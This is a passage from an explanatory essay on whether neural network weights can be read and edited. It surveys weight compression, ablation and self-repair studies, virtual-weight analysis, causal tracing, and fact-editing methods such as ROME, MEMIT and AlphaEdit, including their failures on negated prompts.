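Shuvaev and colleagues imitated this with two networks. The large one performs a task. The small one serves as the genome, taking the labels of two neurons in the large network and outputting the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to predict the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with those predictions, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they tested the large network using only the weights the small one generated.

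On handwritten digits, this method compressed about 600,000 weights by a factor of 322. The generated network recognised 94% of the digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights as well as their typical sizes. On small colour photographs, accuracy was 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training. On a simple video game, performance stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression.

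These results show that a few numbers can generate many useful weights, but they are weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way. The cycle favoured large networks that the small one could generate, much as sparse training favours networks with few connections. The small network's roughly 2,000 numbers are also no easier to read than the large network's weights. This kind of compression produces pleiotropy, because each number helps to set a great many connections and changing one alters the large network in many places. If a genome is hard to read partly because it is so short, that reason applies less to the weights of a large network, which do not have to be compressed in the same way.

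### Weights without an embryo

A gene affects a trait through protein folding, cell division, mechanical forces within tissues and a good deal of chance. Mitchell and Cheney stress that the embryo builds its own decoder as it develops, since each new type of cell reads the genome differently from the last. A network has no comparable stage between its weights and its output, so anyone with the weights file can calculate exactly how changing a weight affects the output for a given input, though the calculation may be long.

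Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could remove a single weight from a language model and restore it at will, whereas a biologist who disables a gene in a mouse cannot restore it and raise the same mouse again. Lillicrap and Kording consider a network far easier to understand than a brain for this reason, and Olah lists access to all the weights among his field's advantages over neuroscience.

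Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact as an objection. They note that biologists know more about organisms than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom, and they take this to suggest that networks are hard to understand. They concede that biology is much older and has received far more funding, which could explain much of the difference. The page also describes a field that mostly studied activations, before most of the work on weights described here. The comparison supports the claim that networks are hard to read today, but it is weaker evidence that they must remain so.

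### Editing without reading the whole

Biology also shows that people can precisely edit a system they mostly cannot read. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first therapy based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It treats sickle-cell disease without making the obvious edit, which would be to correct the faulty letter in the haemoglobin gene.

Before birth, people make a different form of haemoglobin, which does not contain the faulty component. A protein called BCL11A largely shuts down production of this fetal form in infancy. Doctors had known for decades that some people keep making fetal haemoglobin as adults, and that those who also inherit the sickle-cell variant tend to have milder disease. This is epistasis, and the therapy relies on it. Doctors remove blood-forming stem cells from the patient, cut the DNA at a site that boosts BCL11A production, and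 return the cells. The patient then starts making fetal haemoglobin again. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

The choice of site matters because the brain and the immune system also need BCL11A, so disabling the gene itself would be dangerous. Casgevy cuts a regulatory switch that acts mainly in developing red blood cells, which lowers BCL11A there and largely spares other cells. The researchers needed to understand one pathway well, without having to explain most of the genome.

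Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar intervention on a language model. In 2024, Llama 3.1-8B ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce examined the activations that were strong at that point and found some they associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. This removed something that interfered with the model's arithmetic but did not repair the arithmetic itself. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

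The Transluce fix changed activations on one question, not the weights, so it shows only that partial understanding can be enough to find a cause. Casgevy's developers still had to look for side effects in patients, and developers of language models have reason to look for them too, since even narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly.

### Studying training instead of finished weights

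If something like evolution produced the weights, their history may explain things that their present state does not. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argues this in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's statement that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent.

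Saphra's main example concerns neurons in image networks that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. She compares them to vestigial organs, which developed early and stayed after they had stopped being useful. Removing such a neuron from the finished network can fail to reveal this, because other parts may have come to depend on it, so performance can drop even if the task doesn't require the neuron.

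For reading weights as a specification, however, the current weights matter more than the history that produced them. A project's history may explain why a strange line is in the code, but the computer runs only the current version. Similarly, a vestigial neuron that still affects the output belongs in the description of what the network does. History is more useful for choosing between explanations and for predicting how the network will change under further training.

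If a structure is responsible for an ability, Saphra expects the two to appear together. Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, using a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Partway through training, some of the model's attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at difficult points of grammar. When the researchers suppressed this structure throughout training, the improvement did not occur, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the structure was responsible. When they suppressed it only briefly, the final model was better, so the structure also seems to compete with other useful ones.

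Saphra also compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting point. If a structure and a behaviour appear together across the runs, the link is less likely to be an accident of one network. Limited access makes such studies difficult, because companies seldom share copies of a model saved partway through training, and outsiders can rarely compare several runs of a large model.

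Developmental interpretability is a research programme that mainly studies how structure forms. Its researchers borrow from statistical physics and biology. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, George Wang, Garrett Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a small transformer through training. It has about 3 million weights, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. At successive stages, they randomly varied the weights of one head near their current values and recorded whether the loss on a particular token rose and fell with the average loss. Doing this for every head gave each token 16 numbers, which describe how the heads are involved in predicting it. A program then drew a map that placed tokens with similar numbers near one another.

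As training went on, the map developed a recognisable shape, with different kinds of token in different regions. Wang and colleagues call this shape a body plan. They could see the induction circuit form. This is a known set of attention heads that continues patterns from earlier in the text, so if "Potter" followed the first "Harry", the model predicts it after the second. They also found a structure that nobody had described before, a "spacing fin" that the model uses to count spaces.

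The induction circuit is a useful check because researchers had already identified it by other means. The shape of the map is less reliable evidence, since programs that flatten 16 dimensions into a picture can distort distances and exaggerate gaps. The method can show when an attention head develops a function and what kind of text that function involves. It can't show which weights to change, because the head is the smallest unit it examines here, and each head in this model contains about 33,000 weights.

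## Whether each part has one job in every context

A label for part of a network, such as "detects curves", has to hold wherever that part acts. Researchers usually test such labels by ablation, but an experiment on a computer chip showed that ablation can mislead even when every part has a fixed job.

### Transistors that seem to belong to one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early processor that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the Atari games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385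 were each needed for only one or two of the games.

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. Suppose one transistor carries the 1 when a sum overflows, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up. Removing it would stop only Donkey Kong. The description "carries the 1" would be correct in every game, whereas "Donkey Kong transistor" would fit all three tests but would not help anyone predict the effect of removing it in a fourth game, or later in Space Invaders.

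Labels based on activity can also be wrong. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped to set it.

Even if removing a part breaks only one behaviour, that behaviour may not be the part's job. The chip's parts do have constant jobs, but at a lower level than the games, much like Cammarata's V-shape neuron. The experiment also supports the genome view's warning against matching parts to whole behaviours. Jonas and Kording thought that removals would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, which is roughly the aim of Gao and colleagues' narrow coding tasks.

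### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

A weight always multiplies its input by the same number, so in one sense it has the same job in every context. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines whether that is enough to make weights readable. The researchers rewrote the 2.9 million parameters of a one-layer transformer as virtual weights between units that people can name. These units are the 4,096 tokens, the 1,024 positions in a text, the 4,096 possible next tokens, and 4,096 transcoder features that replace the MLP layer's 1,024 neurons.

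The rewriting adds no information, but it produces far more numbers. Multiplying two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million numbers gives a table of almost 17 million links from tokens to next tokens. Including positions as inputs brings this table to 21 million links. Each of the four attention heads also needs three tables: one for which inputs attend to which, one for the head's effect on the features, and one for its effect on the next-token scores. Those twelve tables contain about 273 million of the 331 million virtual weights.

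The researchers define a virtual weight's effectiveness as the estimated KL divergence that results from removing it, and its helpfulness as the average rise in loss, which is negative for a harmful weight. Both are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a rise of 0.01 nats means the right token's probability fell by about 1% of its value.

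For a virtual weight w that leads directly from the current token to the score of a possible next token, the effectiveness wherever the current token occurs is about

½ × w² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for that next token. This explains how a large weight can be almost irrelevant. Suppose the interference weight from "IN" to "utions" is 2, but the rest of the model keeps the probability of "utions" at 0.0001. The formula gives 0.0002 nats. A weight of only 1 leading to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105 nats, more than 500 times as much. The little effect that the "utions" weight has is always harmful, because it can only take probability away from the tokens that do follow "IN".

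### Reading connections one at a time

The researchers found this weight while studying how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the right token is "E", but none of the model's three paths gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly highly. Someone who read only the strongest connection in each path would make three wrong predictions.

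Another example is a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Attention's detection of the surrounding code matters more, as do negative weights from spaces and other blank tokens, which keep the feature off unless the current token is a line break. Each position weight has the same direct effect every time, but reading it alone wrongly suggests that the feature detects where a token is.

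A feature's largest weights sometimes reflect what it does. A feature for Chinese text has its largest outgoing weights to the tokens from which the model builds Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest outgoing weights to Arabic tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

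### How much can be removed

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raises it by a little under 0.1. Both increases are small compared with the intact model's loss of 3.38. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, made the model much worse.

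They also measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% lowered the loss. Even counting only those with a statistically clear benefit, the whole model would have tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than its original 2.9 million parameters. However, most help very little. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, which would leave some 8 million to read. That estimate adds up the effects of removing weights separately, and removing many together could have a different effect.

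These results make it hard to defend reading a network by labelling its units and then following the largest connections between them. Interference occurs even in the direct path from tokens to next-token scores, where the labels at both ends are certain, and would also occur between perfectly labelled neurons. The researchers expect similar interference between parameter subcomponents, because these also pass information through the residual stream. Weight-sparse networks should have less of it, because the product of two matrices that are almost all zeros is mostly zeros.

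The millions of small contributions are some evidence for the genome view, but the researchers suspect that the list is long partly because they chose the wrong units. Suppose 500 of the tokens belong to one language and tend to follow one another. A table of token pairs needs 250,000 entries to express this, whereas a description that treats the language as a unit needs one. Nobody has yet found units that shorten the whole list in this way. The model is also tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the small contributions may come from incomplete training.

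These readings are also hard to use for edits. A researcher can delete the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" in the expanded model, but the original file has no corresponding number. Changing the vector for either token would also alter that token's links with other tokens.

### Different weights for the same function

The original weights are also ambiguous, because different values can produce the same outputs. If the incoming weights of neuron 1 in the two-neuron distance network are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved, the inputs 7 and 4 give an activation of 6 instead of 3, but the output is still 6 × ½ = 3. This works for every input and any positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

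The same edit can therefore have different effects in two networks that behave identically. Adding 0.1 to neuron 1's first incoming weight changes the output for inputs 7 and 4 to 3.7 in the original network, but only to 3.35 in the rescaled one. Raising that weight by 10% gives 3.7 in both. Reading the product of the incoming and outgoing weights also avoids the problem, because rescaling doesn't change the product.

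Neurons within a layer can also be reordered without changing the output, if their weights move with them. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron's sign is partly arbitrary too, because only one of its two weighted sums passes through the nonlinear function. Reversing the signs of the other sum's weights and of the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but swaps the neuron's positive and negative activations.

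*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that a ReLU network's weights can often be recovered from its behaviour alone, except for the order and scale of its neurons. In some networks, other changes to the weights also leave the behaviour the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a neuron with no incoming signal, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1.

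Reordering and rescaling leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so they don't threaten a specification. They rule out treating the raw size of one weight as its importance, but they leave all four views intact. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a more serious case, where the changed weights respond only to patterns missing from the data. If a pixel is black in every training image, for example, its weights can take any value without affecting the network's output on those images. Two networks that differ only in these weights will match on all the training data but may disagree on an image where the pixel isn't black. A description of such a weight can therefore be correct on the training data and fail elsewhere.

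### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations may fit the same weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search thoroughly and looked for every explanation that passes the field's usual tests. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

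They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, accepting only those consistent with the activations from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the steps. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

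When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

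Some of this ambiguity arises because the allowed explanations translate activations into true and false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. If the reader treats anything above 0.5 as true, the neuron is an OR gate. With a threshold of 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings can pass, although a better description is that the neuron counts the true inputs. The weights show the counting directly, so reading them removes this ambiguity.

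The 85 circuits are a bigger problem because they give conflicting accounts of which parts perform the task. The replication of sparse training showed that a circuit can do the task on its own without being the one the full network uses. VPD's stricter test has not produced a unique answer either, since repeated runs gave quite different pieces.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for a specification, provided that all the accepted descriptions lead to the same predictions about edits. But two circuits can lead to different predictions about removing a neuron if only one of them includes it. If the network contains both circuits, removing the neuron may do little because the circuit without it still works.

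### When other parts compensate

Language models can partly compensate when one of their layers is disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss in the token's score. Some researchers had attributed such compensation to dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

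*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation for the loss of single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation amplifying the remaining signals.

An important part can look unimportant when other parts compensate for its removal. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help to supply "Mary". The right name's lead over the wrong one was 2.57, and removing all three heads reduced it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

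A simple network shows why testing parts one at a time can miss a backup:

main = relu(x)

backup = relu(x − main)

output = main + backup

For x = 3, the main neuron outputs 3 and the backup outputs 0. Removing the backup changes nothing, so the backup seems to have no function. But if the main neuron is removed instead, the backup outputs 3, so the final output is still 3. Only removing both neurons shows that the network needs one of them.

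Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part using only each part's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head before and after disabling the main heads. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

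In the simple network, a reader can also see from the backup's weight of −1 from the main neuron that it will respond if the main neuron stops activating, without having to disable anything. The backup has the same job in both cases. It computes the difference between x and the main neuron's activation, and that difference is zero while the main neuron works.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair in language models has this form. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal behind the verdict. They weakened and then reversed that signal by degrees, measuring the contribution of later parts at each step. Of the 81 later parts, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas emergency backups would have stayed inactive until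 the damage reached some level and then switched on. Of these 68, 52 changed in the opposite direction to the main signal, typically opposing the verdict less as the signal weakened.

The weights partly predicted how strongly a main neuron was linked to a later part. The link tended to be stronger when the direction the neuron wrote to more closely matched the direction the later part read from, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match did not predict the link's exact strength or whether the later part would oppose the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and they chose parts that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Still, the result supports the idea that a part can follow one rule throughout, even when its contribution to the answer changes sign.

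Redundancy makes it harder for methods that split or prune a network to identify which parts are needed. In the simple network, a decomposition could keep either the main neuron or the backup, treat the other as unimportant, and still pass VPD's test for that input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights have a related problem, because a weight will seem to matter less than it does if other weights make up for its removal.

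The problem may be smaller in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of the same family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers disabled enough of the heads that supply the right name to remove 0.5 from its lead. In the model with 410 million weights, the other parts made up for all of the loss. In the model with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. One reason is that the small model has heads that strongly reduce the score of the name it is about to predict, and they reduce it less when that score falls. These heads are much weaker in the large model, so they compensate less. If the pattern holds for other tasks and at even larger sizes, removing a part will reveal more about its importance in large models than in the small ones on which researchers developed the test.

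## Whether finding where a fact is stored tells you how to change it

Most attempts to edit a language model's weights by hand have tried to change single facts, such as which city a building is in. Facts are convenient because a short prompt is enough to check whether the model's answer has changed. The usual approach, locate-then-edit, is to find the layer that seems to hold a fact and change the weights there. Its early successes looked like good evidence that researchers could read at least this part of a model's weights.

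### Causal tracing

The standard way to find where a model stores a fact is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is "is in downtown" and the object is "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

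In the clean run, the model gets the unaltered prompt, and the researchers record its activations at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, which leaves the model little information about which building the prompt names. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which questions how useful tracing is for editing, gives an example in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

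In the restored run, the researchers keep the same noise but put back the vector from the clean run at one token and one layer, then let the model continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector must have carried information about the answer. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect effect, and repeating the run for every token and layer maps where the information is.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, by adding noise and then restoring some of the network's internal vectors. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers. Restoring only their outputs around that place regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention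 layers. Restoring vectors just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. The paper based this on causal tracing, which only measures activations, so it still had to explain how the weights produce them.

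### A weight matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP layer's second matrix, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations at the subject's last token form a key, k, which identifies the subject. W maps this key to a value, Wk, which holds what the model knows about the subject. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.) In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

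To change a fact, one needs a new matrix W' that returns a new value v for the key k, and that changes the values for all other keys as little as possible. If "as little as possible" means the smallest total squared error, there is an exact solution:

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The difference v − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the memory's current output for k. C measures how strongly the other keys point along each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying k by the inverse of C shifts the edit's read direction away from directions common among the other keys. The added matrix has rank one, like a parameter subcomponent, with C⁻¹k as its read direction and L as its write direction. The method is therefore called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

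A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the memory returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is k = (1, 0), and its new value is v = (0, 2). Then L = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the new matrix is

W' = [0 0; 2 1]

with the semicolon separating its two rows. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), because that key is perpendicular to k. But the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with k. The old matrix returned (0.6, 0.8) for it, whereas the new one returns (0, 2), exactly the value meant for k. If the two keys stood for two towers, moving one to Paris would have moved the other as well.

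### Where the new value comes from

ROME's formula requires a key and a value. The key is easy to get by running the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name and averaging the activations.

The value is harder to find, because nobody knows how the model represents "is in Paris" as a vector of 1,600 numbers. Meng and colleagues therefore search for it with gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output at the subject's last token until the model answers "Paris". A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the model's predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing. The theory of the weights determines where and how to write the value, but the value itself comes from a search that mainly rewards one answer.

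To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on one layer also succeeded on all the edited prompts, but on only 87.9% of paraphrases, and the old answer stayed more likely for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

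The edits could affect more than one phrase. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the information. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

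"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" notes that its edits work in only one direction, which fits poorly with the idea of a stored fact. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing both takes two edits, so the memory seems to hold one-way associations rather than facts as a person would list them.

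### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which finds a new value for each fact and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. In each layer it uses one formula for all the facts together, which *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives as

W' = W + (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

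where the columns of K and V are the new keys and values. MEMIT does not force the memory to return exactly the new values, but balances them against the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the value for (1, 0) only halfway, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1). *MetaKE* (2026) shows that in real models the fraction that gets written differs from one request to the next, so the value that the search planned is not the value the weights end up with.

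AlphaEdit, which *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced, protects old keys more strictly. It collects a large sample of keys for knowledge to preserve and finds the directions that they hardly use, known as their null space. It then allows the edit to read only from those directions. Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is the key to protect. The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.8, −0.6), and an edit that reads from there gives

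W' = [0 0.75; 2 −0.5]

This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 2) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, it moves (0, 1), which ROME's edit had left alone, to (0.75, −0.5). Protecting that key too would make the edit impossible, because there would be no direction left for it to read from. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so an edit can protect many more of them, but still only a limited number.

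*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested the limits of the AlphaEdit method. After 2,000 edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one in over 99% of cases on all three of the original models. After 5,000 edits, the figure was 48 to 49%, about chance, on every model they tested at that scale. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. They could not explain this result, and it may be an error in the evaluation.

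AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where fewer than half of the edits succeeded. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit is based on the assumption that the matrix's output is added unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is why it failed on Gemma-2. If so, the description of the MLP as a simple memory is accurate for only some transformer designs.

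### Edits at layers where tracing finds little

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited it with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing found there.

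The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success by itself, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly because nearly all the edits worked. The average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with stricter measures of success, a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods. They also tried different tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the model had to be edited to answer correctly despite noise in the subject, a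 task almost the same as tracing.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because the residual stream is a running total, an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose that layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 12 add 10 to the score for "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", although layer 5 is unchanged. The sickle-cell therapy also leaves the original fault in place, but its developers knew which pathway they were changing. A ROME edit can succeed even if nobody knows where the model stores the original fact.

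Hase and colleagues still credited tracing with helping to identify the subject's last token as important, and edits do work better there. Park and Jo (2026) confirmed this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which covers models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same token and the same early-to-middle MLP layers as in ordinary language models, and edits worked best in roughly that region. But the best layers for editing did not quite match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose them by trying several. Others have dropped tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, uses ROME at a software library's default layer.

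### One fact in several wordings

A fact may not have a specific location in the weights at all. In *KLoB*, Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023) proposed three tests for any method of locating facts. It should point to the same weights however the fact is worded, give more similar results for related facts than for unrelated ones, and single out no particular weights when the input is a string of random words.

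Causal tracing does badly on the first of these tests in the few cases that *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes. In GPT-2 XL, it traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. These are hand-picked illustrations, and the results tended to fall in the same part of the model, but an edit has to be made in a particular layer.

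Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide larger-scale evidence in *Knowledge Localization*. They tested several wordings of each fact with three methods that trace facts to individual neurons. A fact's consistency score is the share of its identified neurons that a method found for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three methods, with an average score of about 0.03. The proportion was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in LLaMA2-7b. These percentages depend on the chosen threshold, but even the facts above it in LLaMA3-8b averaged less than 0.2.

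The methods for finding neurons could be unreliable, so Chen and colleagues also tried erasing facts by setting the chosen neurons' weights to zero. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the erasure scored 0.34 on the wording used to find the neurons but only 0.04 on other wordings. For the consistent facts, the two scores were about equal. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

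Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. On this account, the model has no single place where it stores the Eiffel Tower's location. It is like a program in which several routines each work out the answer for a different form of the question, so changing one routine leaves the others as they were.

The methods may also find something broader than the fact. *SCAN* (2026) traced prompts about people's languages to interpretable features, some of which represented language in general. The features at the subject's last token were again the most specific to a fact.

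### Asking what is not the case

The usual tests measure how often an edited model gives the new answer when asked for it, but seldom whether it also gives that answer when it shouldn't. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked for this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made up to 2,000 edits for each combination.

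One of the edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with something else. It often completed both with "English". On the CounterFact questions, Llama produced the new answer to 67 to 77% of the negated prompts and Qwen to 52 to 75%, depending on which of the nine editing methods was used.

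The researchers then reversed the test by using the edit to insert the negated sentence, "is not English". When they asked the plain question afterwards, Llama answered "English" in 76 to 86% of the CounterFact cases. The word "not" had made little difference in either the edit or the question.

In a separate test, the edited models had to judge whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama.

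| Dataset | Gives the new answer to the plain prompt | Gives the new answer to the negated prompt | Judges the new statement true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |

Qwen did much worse at judging statements. After editing with AlphaEdit, it gave the new answer to 86.0% of the CounterFact prompts but accepted only 31.2% of the corresponding statements. With MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The scoring rule makes such results look slightly worse than they are, because it leaves out statements that a model accepted both before and after the edit but keeps those it stopped accepting.

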